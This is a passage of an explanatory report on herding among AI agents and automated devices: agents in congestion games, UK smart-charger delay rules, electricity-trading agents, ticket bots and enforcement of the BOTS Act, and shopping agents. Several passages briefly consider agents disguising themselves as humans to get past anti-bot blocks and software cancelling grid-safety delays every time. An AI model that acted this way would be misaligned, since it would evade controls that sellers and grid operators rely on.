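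Agents in all-Flash-Lite groups won 37% of the time, about as often as with coin flips (38%). Agents in all-Pro groups won about 30% of the time. In the all-Pro groups, the variance of the split was 2.6 times that of coin flips, and the pairwise correlation was 0.16.

When both models played together, the correlation between Pro agents' choices was 0.22 to 0.25. A simple model explains this by assuming that every Pro agent applies the same rule to the recent results, follows it with probability q, and otherwise chooses the other side. If the rule favors each side equally often, the correlation between two agents' choices is (2q − 1)². Chong and colleagues estimated from the play of single Pro agents that q is 0.74, which gives a correlation of about 0.22.

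The more agents used the stronger model, the less it helped them. One Pro agent among ten Flash-Lite agents did slightly better than the others, though the difference could be due to chance. Six Pro agents won 27% of the time, while the five Flash-Lite agents playing with them won nearly 44%. Six agents that tend to choose the same side are often the majority by themselves, much like the clones in Challet and Zhang's simulation. The experiment had only one to three runs for each mix of models.

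Ezaki and colleagues also tested a self-defeating forecast in the two-road experiment. They gave groups of 50 agents running on GPT-5.4 mini a daily message naming the road that had been less crowded the day before. Trips averaged 64 minutes, close to the 60.8 expected if each agent had flipped a coin. They then added a sentence warning that many drivers were expected to see this information and switch to that road. About 96% of the agents then took the other road, and trips averaged 95 minutes.

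The warning was wrong every day, since hardly any agents switched. Arthur's simulated people would have dropped a forecasting rule that failed this often. The agents could see their own slow trips, but all ten groups remained stuck when the researchers extended the experiment to 100 rounds. Agents running on Claude Haiku and Gemini also avoided the recommended road more after the warning, but they didn't settle on one road as completely. Groups of 20 people who read the same warning stayed close to an even split.

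In groups of 20 agents, warning five of them shortened the average trip from 71 minutes to 65, while warning all 20 lengthened it to 95. Agents that weren't warned received the previous day's travel times. The five warned agents avoided a road that slightly too many of the others preferred. In groups of 15 agents and five people, the people increasingly took the road the agents avoided, and their trips averaged 44 minutes, compared with 80 for the agents.

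An operator who tests one agent at a time would miss the effect of the warning, because each agent's reasoning can look sensible by itself.

### Letting agents talk or randomize

Agents might avoid overloading a resource by discussing who should use it. *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (Takata, Masumori and Ikegami, 2025) describes a simulation in which 20 GPT-4o agents moved around a grid with a bar in the middle and could message others nearby. The bar was crowded once it held 12 agents, but only those inside were told so. The prompt contained no instruction to visit the bar, but most agents went. In all ten runs, attendance settled slightly above 12.

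The agents responded to crowding. Agents inside the bar chose to stay where they were in 76.5% of steps when it was comfortable and 42.4% when it was crowded. Those that had been inside longer were more likely to remain. In another simulation, several groups discussed the crowding and left together, which made the bar comfortable for the rest.

Attendance in the bar simulation was much steadier than in a group that swings between full and empty, but the messages may not be the reason. Takata and colleagues didn't run the simulation without them. The agents also started at random positions and moved one square at a time, which spread out their arrivals much as jitter would.

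Agents that can't communicate may still make different choices if something distinguishes them. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had two copies of a model play a game once, after telling each that the other player ran on the same model. In games where both players gain by choosing differently, GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 on a scale where 0 is the equilibrium result and 1 is the best possible. Three open-weight Gemma models scored below −0.5, close to the worst result. Two copies that read identical text have no reliable way to choose differently, so the GPT-5.6 Luna copies probably relied on one being Player 1 and the other Player 2.

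Deciding whether to use a crowded resource may be harder for language models when more agents are involved. When Sinishaw and colleagues put four to six agents into congestion games with two options, most of the open-weight models did worse than the equilibrium, and with three options nearly all of them did. Because of the cost, they didn't test their two strongest models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash, in these larger games.

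In the naming experiment, Ballestero and colleagues found that telling models they faced a copy of themselves changed their written reasoning but had little effect on how often their answers matched. Telling a model to list many valid answers and then pick one at random reduced matching more. The models also differed greatly. Two copies of Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same answer 12% of the time, while two copies of Gemma 3 27B did so 93% of the time.

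Chong and colleagues gave every agent a private random number in each round, which it could use or ignore. The correlation between Pro agents fell from 0.24 to 0.01 in groups with two Pro agents and from 0.25 to 0.09 in groups with six, but hardly changed in groups with three. The Pro agents still didn't regain an advantage over Flash-Lite. They seem to have made little use of the number, since their choices matched the obvious rule (side A if the number is below one half) 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

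Mori and Johnson suggest letting the language model set the probability of making a request while ordinary code makes the random draw. Demand could still swing if every copy of the model raised its probability after the same quiet round. The method suits an operator that runs all the agents and can hold each one's probability to C/N, the capacity divided by the number of agents. Agents that work for different users have a reason to set the probability higher. With three agents and capacity for one, if the other two keep to 1/3, an agent wins 4/9 of the time by making a request and 1/9 of the time by staying away, which wins only when both others make requests. Once all three raise their probability to 1/2 in response, the overload rate rises from 25.9% to 50%, even though every draw is independent.

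## Car chargers and home batteries that follow the same electricity price

Many households already let software decide when they use electricity. A car charger, heat pump or home battery can follow a tariff that is cheaper at night, or prices that change every half hour. This software doesn't need a language model, but it still responds to a common signal, the price. The UK government's *Smart Secure Electricity Systems (SSES) Programme* (2025) puts the typical saving from smart charging at around £330 a year for drivers who charge at home.

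If the cheap rate starts at midnight, chargers set to use it all start at midnight. A price feed has the same effect when each device picks the cheapest half hour from a list published in advance, since the list doesn't change when thousands of devices choose the same slot. Heat pumps may also start together shortly before the price goes up, to warm homes at the lower rate. Batteries can change demand by more than their power rating because they can supply power as well as take it. One that goes from charging at 3 kilowatts (kW) to discharging at 3 kW changes the load on the grid by 6 kW.

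### Sudden jumps and high peaks

The wires of a power grid store almost no energy, so power stations have to supply at every moment what customers are using. When demand jumps, the extra energy comes at first from the spinning generators. They slow down, and the frequency of the alternating current falls below its normal value, 50 cycles a second in Britain. If reserves are large enough, they make up the difference within seconds. Otherwise, the frequency keeps falling until automatic switches cut off some customers to protect the rest of the grid. A sudden drop in demand pushes the frequency up. A jump at midnight is at least predictable, so the operator can pay plants to be ready for it.

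Cables and substations have a different limit. They can overheat if the total load stays too high, however gently it rose.

Without a night tariff, charging is somewhat spread out because drivers get home at different times. In *The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* (2021), an impact assessment for the law of the same name, the energy department (BEIS) expects much weekday home charging to fall in the existing evening peak, for instance between 5 and 7 p.m. It also cites an estimate that the average driver needs about 2,000 kilowatt-hours (kWh) a year. That is 5.5 kWh a day, or 47 minutes on a 7 kW charger.

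Suppose 500,000 drivers plug in at times spread evenly over those two hours. At most 39% are charging at once, drawing about 1.4 gigawatts (GW). If they all wait for a cheap rate at midnight, they draw 3.5 GW. The tariff has moved their demand out of the busiest part of the evening, as intended, but the new charging peak is two and a half times as high as the old one.

In a British trial called Electric Nation, demand surged at 22:00 among drivers who had chosen to delay their charging, according to BEIS. The surge was greater than the normal peak at the end of the rush hour. It stayed within the substation's limits, probably because households were using little electricity for anything else at that hour. BEIS gives no figure for either peak, so the trial doesn't show how large a peak delayed charging could create elsewhere. Substations will have less spare capacity at night as more homes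 heat with electricity and charge batteries on the same cheap rate.

### The random delay in British law

*The Electric Vehicles (Smart Charge Points) Regulations 2021* require a car charger to wait a random time of up to 600 seconds before it starts charging or changes its charging rate. Programmers call this remedy jitter. The charger draws a new delay each time, to the nearest second. The maximum delay must be remotely adjustable, up to 1,800 seconds. The rules came into force on June 30, 2022, and cover new chargers sold in Great Britain for homes and workplaces, but not public chargers or rapid chargers of 50 kW or more.

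The owner can cancel the delay. It also doesn't apply when another system has already added an equivalent one, or when the charger is providing a service that has to respond quickly to the grid.

In its 2021 response to a consultation, the UK government said the delay would reduce the risk to the grid when many chargers switch on or off at the same time. Smart meters already used a delay of this kind. Supporters thought it would help particularly after a power cut, when every car that was charging would otherwise start again at once. Many respondents worried that the delay would annoy drivers, so the default is short and users can override it. The government also said that ten minutes might not be enough as the number of electric cars grew.

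The same consultation led to a second precaution. The government had first proposed that chargers should wait by default for a fixed off-peak period, but respondents warned that this could cause a second peak. The law instead defines peak hours, 8 to 11 a.m. and 4 to 10 p.m. on weekdays, and lets manufacturers choose default hours outside them. The government hoped they would choose different hours. But 10 p.m. is an obvious time to start, and the surge in the Electric Nation trial also came then. Variety among manufacturers may not help much either, because three of them accounted for about 70% of government-subsidized home installations in 2020.

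Some companies read the right to override as permission to let users switch off the delay permanently. In December 2025 the UK government called this a "global override" and said it left the risk of "herding" in place. This is herding only in the looser sense. Under the government's draft *Energy Smart Appliances Regulations 2026*, users could still cancel the delay, but only for one use at a time. From the end of 2027, the draft would also extend the delay to home batteries and to heat pumps and several other kinds of electric heating. As of August 2026, the 2021 regulations were unchanged. BEAMA, the manufacturers' trade body, wants the government to keep the delay to a minimum.

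The new limit on overrides would work on people who can't be bothered to cancel the delay every night. It might do little about an agent told to start charging as soon as the price falls, because software can easily cancel the delay every time.

The delay's effect so far is also unclear. In early 2023, manufacturers reported that over 90% of charger models on the market had the required features, apart from security features that became compulsory later. But a UK government evaluation found that use of the delay and of default off-peak hours still appeared "immature", and some sellers had permission to keep selling chargers that didn't comply.

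The new plans cover power cuts in more detail. The government proposes that when the power comes back, devices should wait a random time before resuming what they were doing. A device managed by an outside company should also drop its earlier schedule and wait for new instructions. A device that someone switches on by hand needs no delay, since people won't all do so in the same second. These would be recommendations at first, and the government intends to make them law from 2029.

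### Half a million chargers at midnight

Suppose N chargers, each with power P, start at random times spread evenly over a window of length D, and each car needs to charge for a time T. Then, until the first cars finish,

rate of rise = N × P / D

and the highest demand is

peak = N × P × min(1, T/D)

With 500,000 chargers at 7 kW, N × P is 3.5 GW. Without a delay, all of this demand arrives within seconds of midnight. With the default delay of up to ten minutes, about 833 chargers start each second, and demand rises by 350 megawatts (MW) a minute. With the maximum delay of 30 minutes, it rises by 117 MW a minute. The rise is very smooth because the chargers draw their delays independently. With the default delay, the number of chargers running five minutes after midnight has a standard deviation of about 350, or 2.5 MW.

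The peak is unchanged. A car that starts at midnight and needs 47 minutes is still charging at 12:10, when the last car starts, so all 500,000 are charging at once and demand is 3.5 GW. The delay lowers the peak only if the window is longer than the charging time. If the same cars started at random over three hours, the peak would be about 0.9 GW. But many drivers don't plug in every day. A driver who charges once a week needs about 38 kWh, which takes five and a half hours, so even a three-hour window would leave the peak at 3.5 GW.

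The delay gives generators time to follow the rise in demand, but it does very little to reduce the peak load on a substation. If 100 homes on one substation are set to charge at 7 kW from midnight, the substation still has to carry an extra 700 kW by 12:10.

The default delay will also become less effective as chargers multiply. If five million responded to the same price, demand would rise by 3.5 GW a minute even with a ten-minute delay. To bring that down to 350 MW a minute, the rate for half a million chargers with the same ten-minute delay, the delay would have to be 100 minutes, more than three times what the law requires chargers to support. The government's plans count on about 4.5 GW of flexible demand from smart charging by 2030, according to BEAMA's *ZEV Mandate changes could delay £1.56 billion in UK EV home charging* (2026).

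Drivers lose little from the delay. A car that needs an hour or two of a seven-hour cheap period can start ten minutes late and still finish in time. The delay costs money mainly when the price rises and the charger runs for another ten minutes, using an extra 1.2 kWh. At the prices in BEIS's assessment (5p per kWh at night and 17p otherwise), that adds 14p to the bill, or about 7p for an average delay.

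### Staggered tariffs and central scheduling

Suppliers could lower the peak by giving households different cheap hours. The 500,000 drivers could be split into six groups, with cheap rates starting an hour apart from midnight to 5 a.m. If each car charges for 47 minutes, each group finishes before the next one starts. But if drivers charge only once a week, all six groups overlap between 5:00 and 5:30 a.m., the peak returns to 3.5 GW, and four of the groups finish after 7 a.m.

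An *aggregator*, a company that controls many households' devices remotely, can do better because it can consider how much charge each car needs and when the driver needs it. It can give each car its own start time or charge it more slowly. The table compares the highest demand from the 500,000 cars under each method. The last row assumes that all the cars are plugged in at midnight and must be ready by 7 a.m.

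| Method | Daily charge, 47 minutes | Weekly charge, 5.5 hours |
|---|---|---|
| All start at midnight | 3.5 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Random delay of up to 10 or 30 minutes | 3.5 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Random start within three hours | 0.9 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Six tariff groups, an hour apart | 0.6 GW | 3.5 GW |
| Ideal central schedule | 0.4 GW | 2.7 GW |

The bottom right figure is high because these cars need 19 gigawatt-hours in total, and delivering that in seven hours takes at least 2.7 GW. Keeping demand that low would mean running each charger at about 5.5 kW all night. The simplest smart chargers can only switch on and off, though BEIS notes that more sophisticated ones can vary their power. In practice, drivers who charge weekly would plug in on different nights, which spreads the demand better than any of these methods.

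Central scheduling has its own risk, because the aggregator's command is itself a common signal. Chargers that respond to an aggregator can skip the random delay, which is useful when the grid is short of power and a ten-minute wait would be too long. The charger maker myenergi tells customers in *Smart charge point regulations explained* that it will enroll their devices in a service run by its partner Axle Energy, which can pause charging when demand is extremely high. But a faulty command, or an attacker who controlled the aggregator's software, could switch every device at once. An aggregator could also cause its own midnight jump in demand by responding to the same price for all its customers.

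In August 2026 the UK government decided that companies controlling home devices remotely will need a licence from March 2028, if Parliament agrees. The licence conditions are meant to stop these companies from adjusting the random delay in ways that endanger the grid. However, the government wants to exempt companies that control devices only for the customer's benefit and don't provide services to network operators or electricity traders. A company that only moves its customers' charging to the cheapest hour might be exempt. Under the draft appliance rules, devices it controls directly wouldn't have to apply the delay either, so such a service could run with neither a licence nor a random delay.

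### Home agents that trade electricity

In the cases so far, the devices respond to a price that someone else has set. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, considers what might happen if AI agents traded electricity for households and affected the price themselves. It describes a future grid in which some homes sell solar power and buy electricity on an open market through such agents.

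The scenario starts with a small piece of good news, such as a favorable weather forecast for renewable energy. Trading bots that scan the news treat it as a reason to buy, and the price rises slightly. Other agents and human traders follow the trend. Trade publications report the rise, which attracts more buyers. The price moves far from the cost of generating power, then crashes when a plant fails or traders take their profits.

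Darius and colleagues argue for this scenario without a simulation or experiment, but they cite evidence for parts of it. Software can already read news, place orders on electricity markets and learn from the results. A study of energy markets by Chang and others found that participants followed one another more during extreme oil price swings and crises, including the SARS outbreak and the financial crisis. This is evidence of real herding, but most of it predates language models, and the markets were not made up of household agents. The example Darius and colleagues give of a sudden collapse is the 2010 flash crash, which happened in the stock market.

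Darius and colleagues also write that herding and tacit collusion (companies keeping prices high without an agreement) are increasingly observed in energy markets. Three of the four sources they cite for this are about collusion: an OECD report, a warning from the British energy regulator and a simulation of competing charging companies. So the claim that household agents would herd is conjecture. Darius and colleagues suggest only that short periods of imitation could be enough to do damage, not that mature trading agents would follow a price indefinitely.

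The first step of the scenario is doubtful too. A forecast of plentiful wind or sun normally makes electricity cheaper, so a competent trading agent would be more likely to sell than to buy. An agent that buys power to charge a car has a reason to wait when the price rises. This is a congestion case, and the waiting tends to damp the surge. The feedback that Darius and colleagues describe occurs only if agents buy because they expect to resell at a higher price. A home battery makes that possible only until it is full, which takes two hours for an empty 10 kWh battery charging at 5 kW.

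## Ticket sales and buying bots

Someone who buys concert tickets to resell can keep buying as long as the tickets sell for more than they cost, whereas a home battery stops charging once it is full. Tickets for popular shows often resell at a profit because their original price is set in advance and is lower than many fans would pay. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Elite Events, a ticket broker, bought tickets to a Metallica concert for $50 to $270 each and resold them for $100 to $400.

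A low enough ticket price leaves more buyers than seats. If the seller serves whoever comes first after a published opening time, buyers compete on speed, and software is faster than people. The opening time is also a common signal that brings everyone to the site at once.

A broker's profit per ticket varies a lot between events. In October 2026 the US government sued REPS & Co, a San Diego broker that allegedly made $833,323 on 7,624 tickets for one Beyoncé concert, or about $109 a ticket, according to Stereogum's *DOJ Sues Scalper For Illegally Buying 18.5M Tickets* (2026). *Ticket Broker Used 1,300 Accounts to Make $833K Off One Beyoncé Concert* (Giacomazzo, 2026) puts the profit across all 18.5 million tickets in the case at $120.8 million or more, which is about $6.50 a ticket.

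A random delay works well for price checks and car chargers but fails for ticket sales. Suppose a seller can fill 10,000 orders and 100,000 agents each want to place one. If they all call in the first second, each has about a 10% chance. An agent that waits two seconds joins the queue behind the other 99,999 and gets nothing. If every agent waited a random time of up to two minutes, about 833 would call per second and the tickets would last 12 seconds. Each agent would still have a 10% chance, and the load on the server would be much lower. But any agent that skipped its wait would be certain to get a ticket, so agents would stop waiting.

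### The Taylor Swift sale of November 2022

Ticketmaster tried to limit the number of buyers before tickets for Taylor Swift's Eras Tour went on sale. Under its Verified Fan system, people register and only some receive a code to buy. Ticketmaster said that more than 3.5 million people registered, and that it sent codes to about 1.5 million and put the other 2 million on a waiting list.

Ticketmaster says that about 40% of invited fans usually show up and buy tickets, averaging three each. At that rate, 1.5 million codes should lead to sales of 1.8 million tickets. Ticketmaster sold just over 2 million on November 15, so it had roughly enough for the buyers it expected.

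But many people and bots without codes also visited the site. It received 3.5 billion requests, four times its previous peak. About 15% of interactions ran into problems, including errors with the codes that made fans lose tickets already in their carts. Ticketmaster slowed some sales and postponed others to keep the site running. Greg Maffei, who headed Live Nation's biggest shareholder, told CNBC that 14 million people, "including bots", had visited a site meant to open for 1.5 million (Fortune, 2022).

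None of these figures separates bots from fans. At a Senate hearing in January 2023, Live Nation's president, Joe Berchtold, testified that the sale drew three times as much bot traffic as the company had ever experienced. He said the bots got no tickets but forced the company to slow and even pause sales. NBC News (2023) also quoted a cybersecurity expert who doubted that an attack caused the failure.

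The company's figures imply that bots sent at most three quarters of the traffic in the Swift sale, provided that both multiples count the same kind of traffic over the same length of time. Total traffic was four times the site's previous peak. Bot traffic was three times its earlier record, which can't have exceeded that peak, so bots sent at most three times the peak. Fans then sent at least as much traffic as the whole site had handled at that peak. The bots' true share was probably well below three quarters, since reaching it would require an earlier peak made up entirely of bots.

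*The bots are stealing the last human part of music* (Anderson, 2026) cites UK government research in which one ticketing platform blocked more than 40 million bot attempts in a month. This count is a poor measure of how many scalpers there were, because one program can make thousands of attempts.

Verified Fan seemed to reduce resale. Ticketmaster reported that buyers had resold or listed less than 5% of the tour's tickets, compared with 20–30% in sales without the system. But it gave that figure soon after the sale, and brokers may have listed more tickets later. All 2 million tickets went to verified accounts, but verification didn't guarantee that the buyer was a fan. The FTC alleges that one broker, Key Investment Group, used 49 accounts to buy 273 tickets for a single concert on the tour, an average of 5.6 per account, just under the limit of six.

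### The BOTS Act and its enforcement

The Better Online Ticket Sales Act of 2016, or BOTS Act, makes it illegal to circumvent the controls that ticket sellers use to enforce purchase limits or rules on the order of purchase. The FTC brought its first cases under the act in January 2021, when three brokers agreed to pay a total of $3.7 million, according to Robertson in *FTC fines three ticket scalping companies for illegally using bots*. They had bought more than 150,000 tickets, so the penalty was at most about $25 a ticket. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), the FTC did not enforce the act again until after President Trump ordered a crackdown in March 2025.

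The FTC sued Key Investment Group that August. It alleges that the company bought at least 379,776 tickets in just over a year for nearly $57 million, and resold some of them for about $64 million. Key Investment Group argued that the law didn't apply because it used no bots. In April 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Maryland rejected that argument and let the case continue (*Federal Trade Commission v. Key Investment Group LLC*, 2026). The court noted that the law covers "any person" and never mentions bots. In June a Maryland judge dismissed a separate suit that resellers had filed to challenge one of the FTC's cases in advance (Koenig, 2026, *BOTS Act Judge Reverses, Tosses Challenge To FTC Case*).

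In September 2025 the FTC and seven states also sued Ticketmaster and Live Nation. They allege that the companies let brokers exceed purchase limits and collected about $3.7 billion in resale fees between 2019 and 2024, according to the trade site PYMNTS. The companies reply that the law targets resellers, not the firms that issue tickets. A judge refused to dismiss the case a year later, and the two sides are now exchanging evidence (Houghton, 2026, *Ticketmaster Must Face FTC Ticket Resale Lawsuit Judge Rules*). In October Live Nation accused the FTC of punishing Ticketmaster for what scalpers do (Houghton, 2026, *Live Nation filing calls FTC suit "perversion" of Bots Act*).

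Only the case against Elite Events has ended. In July 2026 the broker and its owners settled for more than $10.7 million, but they will pay $300,000 because they can't afford the rest. The FTC's *EliteEvents Complaint* (2026) alleges they amassed over 86,000 tickets for events where they exceeded the ticket limit, so the payment is about $3.50 a ticket. That is a small deterrent for a business that allegedly sold some tickets for $50 or more above cost. The settlement also bans the owners from using multiple accounts to get around limits, which may matter more to them than the payment.

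### Scalpers' bots and fans' agents

When ticket sales open, the server can't easily distinguish a scalper with a thousand accounts from a thousand agents that may each be buying for a real fan. The two call for different treatment because blocking the scalper's accounts removes the demand behind them, while fans whose agents are blocked will try to buy tickets themselves.

Brokers don't always need software to buy tickets. Elite Events allegedly employed hundreds of people, many of them abroad, and REPS is accused of hiring buyers in the Philippines. A test that only checks whether a buyer is human would let these workers through and block a fan's AI agent.

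Fans' agents could overwhelm a sale even if no scalpers took part. Suppose each of the 1.5 million people with a code for the Swift sale had sent an agent, and each agent had checked the site once a second for ten minutes. They would have made 900 million requests, slightly more than Ticketmaster's previous peak of about 875 million.

Agents could also disrupt the seller's planning. Ticketmaster invites more people than it has tickets for because most of them don't buy. If agents acted for all 1.5 million people invited and tried to buy three tickets for each, demand would reach 4.5 million tickets. To match demand to the 2 million available, Ticketmaster would have to invite fewer than 700,000 people.

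Agents may also make it harder to tell fans from scalpers. The complaint against Elite Events describes a "playbook" for finding shows that sell out fast by following social media trends, sellers' alerts and resale prices. An ordinary user could ask an agent to do all of this and buy whatever looks underpriced. Many such agents would read the same resale prices and pick the same shows, even though each had only one account.

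The BOTS Act doesn't appear to forbid an agent that uses its owner's account, waits its turn and stays within the purchase limit. It's less clear whether the Act forbids an agent from disguising itself as a person to get past a block on automated buyers. That might depend on whether the block is used to enforce purchase limits or the order of the queue. The FTC's cases against brokers don't settle this, since they concern buyers with many accounts. Under the Maryland court's reading, the law doesn't single out software, but it also doesn't exempt a well-meaning fan whose software gets round a control.

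Ticket sites' terms can be stricter than the law. Ticketmaster's May 2026 terms include a clause against automated purchasing, according to ConductAtlas' *Ticketmaster Terms of Use* (2026). Read literally, such a clause covers a fan's agent as well as a scalper's bot.

Ticket sellers have been partnering with AI services. In *Machine shall talk to machine …. And in other news (06.11.26)*, Chambers (2026) lists launches by the resale site StubHub in ChatGPT in December 2025 and on Claude in April 2026. SeatGeek joined Google's AI search in December 2025 and ChatGPT in March 2026, and Ticketmaster partnered with Gemini in August. Several of these announcements promise help with finding events, which is much more limited than letting an agent compete for seats.

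Meta launched Muse in September 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates*, describes it as an agent that acts on its user's behalf. Ticketmaster is connected to Muse, but Schwenger (2026), in *Ticketmaster wird erster Musikpartner für Metas KI-Agenten*, mentions only that users can see events, seats and current prices. Such an arrangement lets the seller decide what an agent may do. In October, Ticketmaster also announced new executives whose work includes blocking bots and verifying identities, according to Houghton (2026) in *Live Music Industry News*.

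### Purchase limits and identity checks

Sellers often limit each buyer to between four and eight tickets, but a buyer with n accounts can get n times the limit. Rate limits on each account have the same weakness. REPS allegedly used about 1,300 accounts to buy tickets for the Beyoncé concert, averaging 5.9 tickets per account.

Sometimes even the limit on a single account seems to have failed. Key Investment Group allegedly used 277 accounts to buy 1,530 tickets to a Bruce Springsteen show with a limit of four tickets per account. At four tickets each, those accounts could have bought only 1,108.

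A limit therefore depends on knowing who is behind each account. Ticketmaster already checked phone numbers, payment cards and internet addresses, but one buyer can cheaply get many of each. The FTC says Key Investment Group obtained more than 13,000 accounts, some bought from strangers, and used devices holding many SIM cards to receive the codes Ticketmaster sent to phones.

In October 2025 Ticketmaster promised two senators that it would limit each person to one account, verified with a Social Security number or other taxpayer ID, according to mxdwn (2025). This is a much better test when people delegate buying to agents, because it checks whether the buyer is a distinct person, regardless of whether software makes the purchase.

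However, visitors from abroad may have no US taxpayer number, and every buyer has to trust the seller with sensitive data. Houghton mentions a newly reported data breach at Ticketmaster's Brazilian subsidiary. A broker can also use the real identities of employees, relatives or people it pays. Even if every account belonged to a different fan, the fans would still all arrive at the opening time.

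### Waiting rooms with random order

A virtual waiting room holds visitors on a simple page and lets them into the shop at a rate the shop can handle. If it admits them in order of arrival, agents race to enter the waiting room first. Some sellers instead give a random place in the queue to everyone who arrives before the sale opens, so an agent that comes ten minutes early has the same chance of an early place as one that comes a second early.

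This removes most of the reward for speed, but everyone still has to be there when the sale opens. Latecomers go to the back of the queue, so a random delay that runs past the opening time is still a bad idea. The waiting page also needs enough capacity of its own. In the Swift sale, only verified accounts could enter the queue, but Ticketmaster says traffic elsewhere on the site still forced it to slow the queue down.

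Putting a queue in random order doesn't keep out false accounts. In October 2026, more than 90,000 users joined the queue for an extra Garth Brooks concert in Kansas City. The singer's team said most were bots. If so, a random order would have given bots most of the early places. Hypebot's *The Bots Are Winning. Now Concerts Are Getting Canceled* (2026) recounts that the bots reportedly held seats throughout the floor and lower bowl so that fans couldn't buy them, and that Brooks canceled the show. Five days later, the singer Sam Fender's presale in Britain had to stop after suspicious traffic caused technical errors.

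Shops can shorten how long a cart holds a seat, or require payment details before holding it. Either would make it harder to block seats without buying them, though a very short hold would disadvantage people who type slowly.

### Lotteries

A lottery lets people enter over several days and then draws the winners. An entry in the first second has the same chance as one in the last hour, so a random delay doesn't reduce the buyer's chance of winning, and jitter works again. If 3.5 million people registered evenly over 48 hours, the site would receive about 20 registrations a second. Winners can also pay at different times, since nobody can take their tickets while they wait. A lottery is a simple example of *mechanism design*, which means choosing rules so that self-interested decisions give a good joint result.

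The weakness is multiple entries. A faster bot gains nothing in a lottery, but a scalper with a thousand entries has a thousand chances. Suppose there are K tickets, each winning entry gets one, and a scalper makes a profit of g on each ticket. If there are M entries in total, each is worth K × g / M to a scalper. Competing scalpers will keep adding entries until that equals c, the cost of one more, which gives

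M = K × g / c

Take a concert with 5,000 tickets, a resale profit of $100 on each and 300,000 fans who enter once.

| Cost of an extra entry | Total entries | Scalpers' share of tickets |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | 5,000,000 | 94% |
| $0.50 | 1,000,000 | 70% |
| $1.00 | 500,000 | 40% |
| $2.00 | 300,000 | none |

Scalpers stay out once an extra entry costs more than about $1.67, the value of an entry when only the fans have entered. So a lottery works much better with a good identity check. But the check has to be expensive to beat at every sale, because a false account that costs $50 to create and enters 100 lotteries costs only 50 cents per entry.

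The singer RAYE's presale for a concert at London's Royal Albert Hall attracted 1.8 million registrations for about 5,000 places. Hypebot reports that RAYE blamed scalpers using AI bots. In a draw among that many entries, with one ticket for each winner, each entry would have a one in 360 chance. At a resale profit of $100, an entry would be worth about 28 cents on average, so anyone who could create accounts for less would have a reason to enter.

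A refundable deposit on each entry can make extra entries harder to fund. If the deposit is $100, a scalper with 200,000 entries would have to leave $20 million on deposit until the draw. But some fans can't spare $100 for a few weeks, and they may be the people the low ticket price was supposed to help.

Multiple entries can be a problem even when nobody cheats. If each winner may buy four tickets and each entry has a 10% chance, four friends who all enter have a 34% chance that at least one of them wins, compared with 10% for someone who wants to go alone. The seller could ask groups to enter together, but this again requires it to identify each entrant.

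Some fans also object that a lottery gives a devoted fan the same chance as someone with a passing interest, whereas in a queue the devoted fan can get up early and wait. AI agents would probably make this worse, because an agent can enter its user in the lottery for every show the user finds vaguely appealing, and the effort of entering used to keep some of those people out. However, if fans use agents to buy tickets in a queue, the advantage there also shifts from the most devoted fans to those with the fastest agents.

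### Higher prices, auctions and resale caps

If the seller charges as much as buyers are willing to pay, nobody can profit from resale and buyers have little reason to hurry. But it is hard to set a fixed price that is high enough to prevent a rush and low enough to fill the seats.

Sellers can use an auction to set the price. Buyers submit bids by a deadline, the highest bids win the available tickets, and every winner pays the highest losing bid. With two seats and bids of $300, $220, $150 and $90, the two highest bidders win and pay $150 each. Someone who wants one ticket can bid what it is worth to them, since a lower bid risks losing the seat without reducing the price they would pay. As in the batch auctions of some financial markets, bidding first brings no advantage. False accounts don't help much either, because the buyer must pay for every ticket they win.

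AI agents could handle a ticket auction well if each user told their agent what a ticket was worth to them. Otherwise, many agents might look up the same resale price and bid up to it. The auction price would then follow that shared signal, and an overestimate of the resale price could push it far above what fans would have chosen to pay.

The main objection to auctions is that they favor people with money. A wealthy person with mild interest can outbid a devoted fan on a low income. Anderson argues that pricing out ordinary fans damages the social value of live music, and an artist who shares that view may prefer a low price with a lottery. A seller could auction some seats and draw lots for the rest, but has to stop buyers from profiting by reselling tickets between the two groups.

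A resale cap keeps the original price low and limits the profit g directly. In the lottery above, cutting the profit from $100 to $10 would keep scalpers out as soon as an extra entry cost more than about 17 cents. Houghton reports that the National Independent Talent Organization, a US trade group, renewed its call for caps after the government sued REPS. In 2023, senators had discussed a stricter measure, making tickets non-transferable, according to WHYY's *Senators grill Ticketmaster after Taylor Swift fiasco* (2023). That would leave scalpers with nothing to sell, but a fan who fell ill would need a refund or an official way to return the ticket.

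Resale price caps are hard to enforce when buyers and sellers can meet elsewhere and pay the difference in private. A platform that earns fees on resale also has a reason not to enforce them strictly. Nor do caps stop fans from racing each other for tickets. If the face price is still below what fans would pay and the seller still serves whoever comes first, their agents will all arrive the second sales open, with or without scalpers.

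## Shopping agents that choose the same product or seller

In experiments, copies of one model often choose the same product when shopping. Agents buying staplers can choose from dozens, so they will overwhelm a seller only if most of them pick the same one. Concert tickets are different, because the number of seats is fixed and fans' agents have to compete for them.

### A mock shop with eight products on a page

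In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), Allouah, Besbes and colleagues built a mock shopping site to see what agents choose when the user hasn't asked for anything in particular. Each page showed eight real products of one type, such as staplers, toothpaste or washing machines, in two rows of four. They ran 1,000 trials for each of eight product types and shuffled the positions every time, so a good spot on the page couldn't explain a product's popularity.

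The agents often concentrated their purchases on a few products and never bought some of the others. But Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash favored different products, so demand should be spread more evenly in a shop whose customers use several models than in one whose customers all use the same model.

In a second set of trials, the researchers also randomly varied prices, ratings, review counts and labels. The table applies their estimates to a product that 10% of agents would otherwise buy.

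| Change to the product | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets an "Overall Pick" label from the shop | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Moves from the second row to the first | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 | 15% | 20% | 16% |
| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" label | 9% | 8% | 8% |

The models differ in how strongly they respond to each change, but they all respond in the same direction. A mix of models therefore spreads demand across different usual favorites much better than it spreads out the response to a change.

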